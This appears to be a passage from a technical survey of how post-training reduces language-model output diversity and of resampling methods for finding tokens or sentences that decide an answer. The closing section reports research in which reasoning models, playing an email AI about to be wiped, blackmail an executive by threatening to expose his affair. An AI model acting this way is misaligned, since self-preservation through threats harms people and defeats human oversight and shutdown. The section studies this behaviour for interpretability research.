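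The first two versions differ mainly in their training data. The reasoning version had learned from only two teacher models, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of its early loss of variety to uniform examples. The comparison is imperfect because the direct-answer version began as a partly trained copy of the reasoning one. Still, the result fits the corrected history of text-davinci-002, since imitation alone can cause a collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found, however, that a fine-tuned model can also be more varied than the texts it is meant to match, depending on the model and dataset.

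The Olmo outputs became less varied in meaning but not in wording. The effective number of different outputs per prompt, measured with embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On creative writing, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version. Some of the lost variety was unwanted, because the base models had produced more wrong answers. Among correct outputs alone, 38% of the loss remained on a basic programming benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions.

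### Typicality bias and Verbalized Sampling

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the collapse to the preferences of the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour the more conventional of two equally good jokes, a model trained on their ratings will learn to tell conventional jokes.

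To test for this *typicality bias*, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. They modelled the rating as true quality plus α times the log of the base model's probability for the answer. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an error of 0.07.

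The effect on training follows from the standard RLHF objective, which rewards good ratings and penalises departures from the base model with strength β. The optimal model raises each base probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, multiplies it by a factor for true quality and rescales the results to sum to 1. Among equally good answers, only the power changes the relative probabilities. With γ = 3, three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

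There is good evidence for the bias, but the bias can't explain the whole collapse. The estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, so the estimate does not show how strong the sharpening should be. In the same paper's test on Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, diversity on a poetry task fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before preference training. Sharpening should also amplify the base model's favourites, but *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the numbers text-davinci-002 preferred were apparently uncorrelated with those davinci preferred.

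Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of just one joke. A collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most typical joke, but when asked for five, it gives its most typical list, which has to contain several different jokes.

In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one text at a time, and larger models gained more. On the poetry task, Tulu 3 kept about 67% of its base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% under ordinary prompting. Human raters scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs of jokes scored 1.83 when requested one at a time, 2.93 when requested as a list and 3.01 when requested as a list with probabilities, so the probabilities added little. They mattered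 more for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

In a later comparison, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers recovered more of the valid answers to simple questions than the original Verbalized Sampling prompt did. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the valid answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 77.6%. For Llama 8B the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Part of the gap came from where the instruction was placed, because plain requests also did worse when they were put in the system prompt, where the original method puts its instruction.

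The probabilities a model writes down for its possible answers are text it generates, and they can differ from how often it gives each answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two for a choice of travel destination. Repeated single choices, 300 at each temperature, were concentrated on very few destinations, while the written distributions were much broader. Finding out what users will receive from the ordinary prompt therefore requires counting the single choices.

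### Whether the lost outputs are gone or only rare

Post-training leaves every token with a positive probability, though top-p sampling can then cut some tokens off. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses a theory of reward training in which training multiplies the base probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β here means stronger training pressure. As β increases, small differences in reward quickly become large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 5 the less rewarded one appears in about 0.7% of runs. A set of sixteen runs would miss it about nine times out of ten.

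A more useful test is to try to bring an answer back with another prompt. Verbalized Sampling shows that this often works. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore diversity on their own, but their main evidence is that switching off the model's written reasoning did not help, which is weak evidence about other prompts. janus had also observed that plausible words usually stayed near the top of the tuned model's list, even when their probabilities were close to zero.

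Strong enough training can also make prompting ineffective. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using questions with two possible answers. The models soon chose the trained side by default. With more training, they chose it even when told to answer from the opposite side, and could no longer identify which answer matched that opposite side. This training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models.

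Even then, the ability was easy to restore. Briefly training Llama 3.1 to recognise which answer expressed which view raised its success at adopting either view on request from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. The recognition questions closely resembled the test instructions, so the model may have learned some of this ability from the training, but a few updates are unlikely to have taught it both cultural positions from scratch.

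*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring some layers of a post-trained model to their pretrained values made its outputs more diverse, even when Verbalized Sampling was already in use. The evidence so far suggests that post-training mostly makes some outputs rare, sometimes so rare that prompts alone do not recover them.

### What an average branching factor hides

The branching factor doesn't distinguish variation in wording from variation in meaning. Suppose two models each write ten-token answers. The first chooses evenly between two synonyms, such as "big" and "large", in three places. The second always uses the same wording except for one token, where it names one of eight cities with equal probability. Each model can write eight equally likely texts, so both have a branching factor of 8^(1/10), or 1.23. But the first model's texts all mean the same thing, so its semantic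 entropy is zero, while the second model gives eight different answers and has a semantic entropy of 2.08.

Rare branches barely affect the average branching factor. A token with probability 0.01 might lead to a completely different continuation, but a step with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has a branching factor of only 1.06.

The branching factor also doesn't account for length. A 50-token text with a branching factor of 1.5 has a total entropy of 20 nats, while a 200-token text with a branching factor of 1.2 has 36 nats, so a model with fewer choices per step can still produce more different texts. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) therefore adds up the entropy along the whole text, including the uncertainty about whether the text will stop.

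### Drawing many outputs as one graph

A drawing can show structure that is lost in an average. janus had plotted continuations as stacked blocks whose heights show their probabilities. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead draw finished texts in *Beyond One Output*. Their tool, GROVE, merges the texts into one graph, where each text is a path. When they asked a model for short biographies of an invented historical figure, most of the paths ran through the name "Elara" and the same sentence pattern.

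In initial interviews with 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks, most said they judged a prompt by reading raw outputs, often five to ten, in notebooks or text files. The researchers talked about the "distribution" of outputs but had no agreed way to define one for text. One asked whether stories with different plots count as similar if the boy is always called Joe and the dog Fido. Long lists of outputs overwhelmed them, and one researcher avoided the problem by setting the temperature to zero.

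GROVE splits each output into words and links every word to the next. It then merges words from different outputs if their embeddings, which take the surrounding words into account, are similar enough. It blocks merges that would create a loop and makes merges less likely between words at very different positions in their sentences. Finally, it collapses unbranched stretches into single nodes. Larger nodes mark words that more outputs share.

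Merging can create sentences that no run produced. If one output is "the botanist discovered a fern" and another is "the engineer discovered a comet", they share the node "discovered", and a reader could trace the path "the botanist discovered a comet". Reif and colleagues therefore draw each output as its own continuous line. They also keep the raw texts beside the graph, and selecting a text highlights its path.

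Three online experiments compared the graph with a plain scrolling list. Participants played the role of game designers looking at descriptions of monsters and places, and each participant used both views.

| Task | Participants (with results for both views) | More accurate view | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of outputs is more diverse | 47 (36) | Graph | 12 points |
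| Answer detailed questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 (26) | List | 6 points |
| Find specific differences between the outputs of two prompts | 40 (40) | List | 10 points |

In the diversity task, the two sets came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the experimenters counted the higher-temperature set as the right answer. This rule is reasonable on average, but a small sample at the higher temperature can happen to be less varied. Participants strongly preferred the graph for this task. Reading the raw outputs worked better for counting names, recognising typical sentences or working out which prompt had produced a sentence. Many participants found the graph cluttered, but about 80% of the comments on combining the two views were positive.

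## Finding the tokens where an answer is decided

A researcher has to resample from every position in a text to find which of the model's choices settled its answer, since an average branching factor does not show this. Bigelow and colleagues resampled this way with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in December 2024, using a method they named *Forking Paths Analysis*.

### From a base path to a curve

The researcher generates one answer by greedy decoding and uses it as the base path. At each position, every token with a probability of at least 5% becomes a branch, up to a limit of ten. For each branch, the model receives the prompt, the base path up to that position and the branch token, and writes 30 continuations. A second model (Gemini 1.5 Flash in this study) extracts the final answer from each continuation.

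Let o(t, w) be the distribution of final answers among the continuations that have token w at position t. The outcome distribution at position t is the average over the branches, weighted by the model's probability for each branch token:

o(t) = Σ p(w) · o(t, w)

The method ignores tokens below 5%, so the researcher has to rescale the remaining p(w) to sum to 1.

In the earlier example of the British head of state, suppose the model gives the current year as 2021 with probability 0.7 and as 2024 with probability 0.3. Queen Elizabeth is named in 27 of 30 continuations after 2021, compared with 3 of 30 after 2024. Her share of continuations at this position is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The base path continues with 2021, which raises her share to about 0.9 at the next position, a jump of 24 percentage points.

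Within a branch, a plain average of the 30 continuations is enough, because the model already produces likely continuations more often than unlikely ones. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues print also multiplies each continuation by its own probability before adding them up, which counts the probability twice.

The error can be large. Suppose half of a branch's probability belongs to a single text that ends in X, and the other half is spread evenly over 50 texts that end in Y. A plain average gives X about 50%. With the extra weights, rescaled to sum to 1, X gets about 98%. These weights would be correct only in a sum that counts every distinct text exactly once. If the GPT-3.5 curves used them, short and predictable continuations had too much influence, and each average effectively used fewer than 30 draws.

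### Detecting change points

Plotting o(t) against position gives one curve per answer. To find sharp changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce the curves to one number per position, the distance between the current distribution and the one at the start:

y(t) = √ Σ (o_k(t) − o_k(0))²

Here k runs over the possible answers. If Elizabeth's share rises from 0.66 to 0.9 and one other answer's share falls by the same amount, the distance is √(0.24² + 0.24²), or 0.34.

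BEAST, a program written to find abrupt changes in satellite data, then divides y(t) into segments and fits a straight line to each. It samples many divisions according to how well they explain the data, rather than returning a single best one. The share of sampled divisions with a boundary at a given position is the probability of a change point there. Bigelow and colleagues count an item as having a change point if the odds of at least one change against none are above 9, or a probability above 90%.

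Measuring distance from the starting distribution can miss a change in the model's answer. If a model begins evenly split between three answers, certainty about the first is as far from the start as certainty about the second, so a sudden switch between them does not change the distance y(t).

BEAST also reported false change points in items where little changed, because it rescales the data, which magnifies small fluctuations. Bigelow and colleagues dealt with this by tuning one setting by hand and adding random noise to y(t). The noise had a variance of 0.03, which is a standard deviation of about 0.17, while y(t) can be at most 1.41. The noise presumably also hides some real but modest changes.

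### Survival analysis

The curve o(t) follows the base path, so a token that could change the answer may barely affect the curve if it is not on that path. For example, a branch with probability 0.06 that reverses the answer moves o(t) by at most 6 percentage points. To detect such tokens, Bigelow and colleagues apply *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

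At each position, the *hazard* h(t) is the total probability of the branches whose outcome distribution lies further than a threshold ε from that of the base path's own token. The survival function is the probability of getting past every position up to t without taking such a branch:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With hazards of 0.1, 0 and 0.3 at three positions, survival is 0.9 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.63.

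The paper prints a different equation, in which S(t) is one minus the product of the hazards. For the same three positions, that gives 1 − 0.1 × 0 × 0.3 = 1, which would mean the run faced no danger. Survival could also never fall as the text went on under the printed equation, but the published curves do fall. So the plots probably follow the standard formula, and the printed equation is probably a slip.

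The main results use a threshold of ε = 0.6. With two possible answers, a branch has to shift each answer's share by more than 42 percentage points to pass it, for example by raising one from 50% to 93%.

### What GPT-3.5 did

Bigelow and colleagues analysed 30 items from each of seven tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
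| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after some flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve maths word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
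| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

In the best-known example, a HotpotQA question, the model first had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the base path, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 of that path, the model began to name Mia Sara, who has the same birthday but is five years older, and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara as the answer. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that token produced a completely different distribution of final answers.

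By the end of this text, the model gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%, although Robin Tunney was the most common answer when the prompt was repeated many times. Only resampling at every position showed that the switch to Mia Sara happened in one step, when the model generated a false claim and then built on it.

Other forks were harder to guess. In a maths problem whose correct answer was 21, the model had written "weekly consumption". If the next token was an opening bracket, which introduced only an optional remark, the most common final answer was $3,528. If the next token was "by", the most common answer was $504.

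Across the base paths, the probability of a change point at a token had almost no correlation with the probability of that token, and the slight correlation was positive, so improbable tokens do not explain the forks.

The 63% for LastLetter is less striking than it looks because, in many of those items, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model began to spell out its answer, then collapsed to one answer. These change points show that the answer was open until the model wrote it, but they don't identify an earlier step that decided it. Many change points in AQuA and MMLU also came near the end. In the stories, the distribution mostly drifted gradually, which the straight-line segments can fit without a change point.

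The two methods also differ on which texts are fragile. The number of change points in an item had roughly zero correlation with its final survival. Some difference is expected because survival counts branches that the base path avoided, but this doesn't easily explain the CoinFlip results. Bigelow and colleagues describe most CoinFlip answers as settled from the start. Yet a survival of 0.20 implies that 80% of sampled runs take a token that lowers the chance of the base path's answer by more than 42 percentage points, so at most about 66% of fresh runs could reach that answer.

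Ordinary sampling noise is unlikely to explain a 42-point difference. Two plain averages of 30 runs, both with a true share of 50%, differ by at least that much only about once in a thousand comparisons, and even less often when the answer is nearly certain. The extra probability weights, however, would make the averages much noisier. The survival formula also applies hazards measured on the base path to runs that have left it by taking a harmless alternative. Until someone recalculates the survival figures with plain averages, they are weak evidence that GPT-3.5 was usually one token away from a different answer.

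### The cost of checking every token

Each item took about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time. A 200-token answer with 1.5 branches per position has 300 branches. Sampling 30 continuations per branch gives 9,000 continuations, or 900,000 tokens if they average 100 tokens each. A text twice as long has twice as many positions to test and continuations twice as long, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the length. Bigelow and colleagues found similar numbers of change points with 10 to 20 continuations per branch, which would cut the sampling by up to two thirds.

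The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes *Pivotal Token Search*, a method that uses less compute and works on problems with a known correct answer. It estimates the model's chance of reaching that answer before and after a stretch of text. If the estimates differ by more than a threshold, it splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, until it reaches single tokens. The search skips stretches where the two estimates are close, so it can miss a token that ruins a solution if a later token in the same stretch rescues it. The developers used the tokens it found as training data, pairing a token that raised the chance of success with one that lowered it.

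Looking for positions where the model is unsure of the next token takes even less compute, since it needs no resampling. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that this method flags choices between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's", that don't affect the answer. A model's internal activations might also help predict forks, and *Token-level uncertainty and hidden state dynamics in language models* (2025) studies these activations together with token-level uncertainty.

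### How far an answer's probability can move

To judge whether a curve is unusually jumpy, a researcher needs to know how much movement to expect. They can calculate this exactly for texts that the model samples in the ordinary way.

Let p(t) be the probability that a run will end in answer X, given its first t tokens. As in the toy model at the start, p(t) is always the weighted average of its possible next values, so its expected change at every step is zero. A sequence with this property is called a *martingale*. Another example is a gambler's fortune when every bet is fair.

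The total movement follows in three steps. First, the changes from start to finish add up to the difference between the final probability, which is 1 or 0, and the starting probability p. Second, the changes at different steps are uncorrelated, because each has an expected value of zero whatever came before it. When the total change is squared, the cross terms therefore average out, and the expected sum of the squared changes equals the expected square of the total change. Third, the total change is 1 − p with probability p, and −p with probability 1 − p. Its expected square is

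p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derive this identity for forecasts updated as an event approaches, such as the chance that the home team wins a basketball game. If the squared changes regularly add up to more than p(1 − p), the forecasts move too much and the forecasting model is flawed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* builds on the same relationship to test whether a person updates their beliefs as a rational learner would.

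In the toy model, X starts at 0.61, so the expected total is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. The first token moves X to 0.95 with probability 0.6 and to 0.10 with probability 0.4, which contributes

0.6 × 0.34² + 0.4 × 0.51² = 0.173.

That is 73% of the total at a single token, with the remaining 0.065 spread over the rest of the text. The contributions of all the positions always add up to p(1 − p), so the same calculation also measures how concentrated a decision is.

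The identity also limits the number of large forks. The total can't exceed 0.25, and a jump of 50 points uses up 0.25 on its own, so sampled runs contain on average at most one jump that large. For jumps of at least 30 points, the limit is an average of 2.8 per run. If the movement were instead spread evenly over 200 tokens, a typical step would be 3.5 points. Large forks are therefore expected to be few, and experiments have to establish how much of the movement happens at forks and how much in small steps.

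None of this holds for a greedy base path, the kind Bigelow and colleagues used. In the toy model, greedy decoding always picks A first, so the chance of X always rises from 0.61 to 0.95. A martingale has no predictable changes, so the chance of X is not a martingale along this path.

A greedy path can even lead to an answer that the model rarely gives. Suppose there are eleven possible first tokens. One has probability 0.10 and leads to Y, while the other ten have probability 0.09 each and lead to X. Greedy decoding picks the first and ends in Y, although 90% of sampled runs end in X. The probability of X falls from 0.9 to 0 on the greedy path, and the squared change of 0.81 is nine times the average for sampled runs. The Mia Sara text is a similar case, since its base path ended in an answer that was not the most common one at the start. To measure how much answer probabilities normally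 change during a model's runs, a researcher should sample the base paths with the same settings as the continuations.

The probability also has to refer to the answer the run eventually gives. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) contrasts this with the answer a reasoning model would give if someone stopped it immediately. Further reasoning may improve or damage the immediate answer, so its accuracy can rise or fall predictably.

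Their experiments show that a model's immediate answer can differ greatly from its final one. They chose 90 points where a small reasoning model's immediate answer to a maths problem was correct, and inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and proposing a wrong answer. The model was then right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, close to the 94.4% it reached without the false correction. A curve of immediate answers would show a large fork here, even though the final outcome hardly changed.

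In another test, Zhou and colleagues chose 379 points where the model's immediate answer was correct and ran four new continuations from each. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the correct answer, and continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. At the 12 points where the original run had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of the new continuations were correct, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. The model often went wrong when continuing from those 12 points, so chance alone doesn't explain the original failures.

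### A thousand continuations per branch

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far more sampling in *Forking Fast*. An autonomous AI research agent did the research and wrote the first draft, under human direction. The study tested two open 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions. It resampled from every token for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. Each branch had 200 continuations, except on two questions, where each had 1,000. The full dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens.

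With 1,000 continuations per branch, most of the jaggedness in the curves disappeared. They were flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed abruptly at a few forks.

To measure the noise, the study divided the 1,000 continuations into separate groups and compared the groups' outcome distributions for the same position. It used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's share. With two answers, this is the difference in one answer's share. On logarithmic axes, the distance fell with group size at a slope of −0.49, and the slopes in the larger dataset were between −0.46 and −0.48. A slope of −0.5 would mean that the noise is proportional to one over the square root of the number of continuations.

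Independent draws must produce this slope, so it isn't specific to language models, but it does confirm that there was no other source of noise. The measured distances were also within 2% of those expected from randomly redrawing the counts. *Forking Fast* describes weighting each continuation by its probability, as the earlier paper does, but its variance formula uses plain counts within each branch, and these measurements also fit plain counts.

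A short calculation shows why the earlier curves looked so restless. Suppose an answer's true share stays at 50% for 200 positions, with one branch at each position. The estimates will still differ from one position to the next:

| Continuations per position | Typical jump from noise alone | Sum of squared jumps over 200 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13 points | 3.3 |
| 200 | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 0.1 |

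Real movement along a sampled path adds up to at most 0.25 on average. With 30 continuations, the noise can add up to thirteen times that, and it will almost certainly produce a jump of more than 30 points somewhere in the text. Even with 200 continuations, the noise can exceed the real movement. The noise is lower at positions with several branches or a nearly settled answer.

The 2024 paper described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as considerably more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested. *Forking Fast* supports the view that most of the small fluctuations come from sampling and that real forks are sparse. The Mia Sara example still holds, because sampling noise would not keep an answer's share near zero at consecutive positions. The change-point counts are also less vulnerable to this noise than the raw curves, because BEAST detects lasting shifts and allows for noise around the lines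 it fits.

However, *Forking Fast* tested different models on only one kind of four-option multiple-choice question, and it did not repeat the survival analysis. Smooth curves on those questions do not rule out more erratic curves in long or open-ended tasks.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for single tokens that sharply lower the chance of solving a maths problem, estimating that chance at every token by sampling continuations. It treats the raw size of a drop as an unreliable criterion, because estimates from a few continuations are too noisy and sampling many soon takes too much compute.

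### Smoothing a smaller sample

If the outcome distribution barely changes between forks, a researcher can combine the counts from neighbouring positions. The estimator in *Forking Fast* does this in three stages.

It first looks for forks with a change-point algorithm called PELT. The algorithm places boundaries so that a constant distribution fits the answer counts within each segment as well as possible, with a penalty for each boundary so that it does not add one for every random fluctuation.

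Within a segment, the estimator then pools the counts from nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight. If c(s, k) is the number of continuations from position s that end in answer k, the pooled count at position t is

Σ exp(−(s − t)² / 2b²) · c(s, k),

where the sum covers positions s in the same segment and the bandwidth b sets how quickly the weights fall. The pooled counts define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of shares that sum to 1. With a bandwidth of two tokens and 20 continuations per position, an estimate in the middle of a flat stretch is about as precise as one from 140 continuations. No pooling crosses a boundary, so a detected fork stays sharp.

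The last stage chooses the penalty, the bandwidth and the measure of fit by cross-validation. With 20 continuations per position, the program sets aside four, fits the model to the other 16 and checks how well the model predicts the four. It repeats this for each fifth of the data and keeps the settings that predict best.

The following multipliers show how many times more continuations the unsmoothed estimate would need to match the average accuracy of the smoothed one:

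| Continuations | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Smoothing 30 continuations at every token therefore works about as well, on average, as collecting 220. The gain shrinks with larger samples because there is less noise to remove. It is greatest when every token is sampled, since each position then has more close neighbours.

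Testing fewer positions saves tokens as well, but it can miss a fork. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 when the positions were four tokens apart to 0.094 at eight and 0.159 at sixteen. Wider spacing hardly increased the error further, since the estimate had already missed the fork.

The averages also hide smoothing's failure to improve estimates around larger forks. When *Forking Fast* counted every change of at least 10 points between neighbouring positions as a fork, smoothing improved the estimates around forks. It had no advantage over the raw data for forks of at least 15 points, which occurred in 35 questions, and did slightly worse for those of at least 20 points, which occurred in 21. Most positions in a text are far from any fork, so an estimator can do very well on average even if it is inaccurate around forks. A simpler version that pooled across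 the whole text, ignoring forks, kept 93% to 96% of the overall improvement but blurred the forks themselves.

The uncertainty intervals are unreliable too. On the questions used to develop the method, the 90% intervals contained the true share only 48% to 64% of the time. This is probably because pooling treats neighbouring positions as if they had exactly the same distribution, so any drift between them makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals. They developed the procedure on two questions from one model, so its settings may suit other tasks less well.

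Anyone repeating the analysis should also check the software. The team found that *ruptures*, the library they used for PELT, can silently replace a custom measure of fit with its default and still return plausible change points.

To find the largest forks, it is more efficient to scan the text with a small sample and then draw new continuations just before and just after each candidate token. These continuations have to be new because the largest of hundreds of noisy differences usually overstates the true difference. With 200 continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to confirm a 20-point fork.

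## Resampling the steps of a reasoning model

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so testing at every token takes a lot of compute, and one token is rarely a complete step of reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from the start of each sentence instead. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a fairly small open reasoning model, and ten hard maths problems that it solved in 25% to 75% of runs. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect solution as base paths, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens.

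### The importance of one sentence

For each sentence, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, then compared the final answers. In the second group, the model may write a different sentence or repeat the original. Repeats make the sentence's effect look smaller, so the researchers dropped runs whose replacement sentence was too similar to the original. They measured similarity with embeddings and set the cut-off at the median for all sentence pairs in their data. The sentence's *counterfactual importance* is the difference in final answers between the runs that keep it and the remaining runs that replace it.

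They measured the difference between the two answer distributions with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ P ln(P/Q), where P is an answer's share of the runs without the sentence and Q is its share with it. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. If the model is right in 50% of runs without the sentence and 90% with it, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51.

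Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that this number doesn't show whether a sentence raises or lowers accuracy. A sentence that lowers accuracy from 50% to 10% also scores 0.51. The score can even be high when accuracy doesn't change. If two wrong answers with shares of 40% and 10% swap shares, it is 0.42. The similarity filter also makes the estimate noisy when the model nearly always writes the same thing. If 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original, only five runs are left for the comparison, and the standard error of an answer's share can reach 22 percentage points. Du and colleagues instead measure the signed change in the probability of the base path's final answer, which they call the step's *advantage*.

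Both sides of such a comparison need fresh continuations, because resampling a step also resamples every step after it. Shah (2026) describes the problem in *Causal Agent Replay*. When a researcher resamples an irrelevant early step of a failed run, some of the new runs avoid the failure because their later steps differ, so the early step looks responsible. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, adds a placebo in which the agent repeats its original action and then continues afresh. In the *Thought Anchors* design, the continuations that keep the sentence serve as this control.

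In one maths problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately at that point does not reveal this rise, because the model has only begun the conversion and has no new result yet.

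The same contrast appeared across the problems. Calculations seemed to matter most with forced answers, but the most important sentences with resampling were those that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, because a calculation often follows almost inevitably from an earlier decision to do it.

Du and colleagues only partly confirm this ranking. They sampled 50 continuations at every step of solutions by small Qwen3 models and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the answer's probability by more than 10 percentage points. In correct solutions by the one model they ran in its reasoning mode, expressions of uncertainty were again among the steps most often consequential, but so were calculations. Very few steps were consequential, about 1.8% for the smallest model with its reasoning mode off and fewer with it on.

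Reading the text is also a poor way to find consequential steps. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the probability of its final answer stayed the same. The second time, it found a sign error in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues asked language models without special training to pick out consequential steps, and the best one scored about one-ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allowed. A category average, such as the finding that planning sentences matter, is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular planning sentence matters.

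### When a removed idea comes back

After a researcher deletes a sentence, the model can still write the same idea two sentences later. Suppose the model takes some action in 80% of runs that contain a plan and in 20% of runs that don't. A researcher removes the sentence that states the plan, but the plan returns in 90% of the new runs. The model then takes the action in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. The measured effect of removing the sentence is 6 percentage points, although the action rate differs by 60 points between runs with and without the plan.

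Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed two measures for this problem in *Thought Branches*. *Resilience* is the number of times an idea reappears after being removed. A program resamples from the sentence and finds the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, the program resamples again from there, repeating until the idea no longer appears or it reaches a limit. *Counterfactual++ importance* repeats the earlier comparison but uses only runs in which nothing similar to the removed sentence ever returns.

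*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports the same redundancy. Intervening on a single step while leaving the rest of the reasoning in place revealed little, because the model could still recover the answer from the other steps.

Du and colleagues regard a low score for such a step as correct. If a model evaluating a logical expression would compute a certain part of it in every run, writing that part down does not change the chance of a correct answer, even though the answer depends on it. Advantage measures whether a step changed the run's likely outcome, while counterfactual++ importance is meant to estimate what would happen if the idea never came up.

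The stricter measure is hard to interpret because the runs in which an idea never reappears are not a random subset. Once a model has chosen to appeal politely to its managers, for example, it is unlikely to write a blackmail plan. The measure then attributes the outcome to the plan's absence, even though the appeal caused it.

Another problem with the similarity score is that embeddings can place contradictory statements close together, as the tests by Hoche and colleagues showed. The score may therefore count an idea as having returned when the model raised it only to reject it.

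Some causes also work only in combination, and testing one step at a time cannot capture them. Shah considers a failure that needs two separate errors. Correcting either error while the other stays in place prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible and their effects add up to about 2. If the other step is instead resampled and usually goes right, neither error seems to matter. Shah's remedy is the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's effect over all combinations of the other steps. In a simulated case with two equal causes, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. Bogdan and colleagues list such overlapping causes as a limitation of their analysis.

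### Self-preservation in a blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. The emails show that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5pm and is having an affair. Some runs end with an email threatening to expose the affair. The reasoning before such a threat often includes sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could easily take as the reason for the blackmail.

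The researchers tested four open reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, one based on Llama and one from DeepSeek. For each model they collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their counterfactual++ importance was very low, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of the runs end in blackmail, that corresponds to a change in the blackmail rate of two to four percentage points. Planning sentences scored higher. The simpler measure had shown fairly similar values for all types of sentence, so this difference depends on using the stricter one.

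The result for planning sentences comes partly from how the runs are selected. A typical planning sentence proposes an email to Kyle that threatens to expose the affair, and a run that never contains anything similar can hardly end in explicit blackmail. For self-preservation sentences, this kind of selection would be more likely to exaggerate the effect than to hide it, so the low value is more believable.

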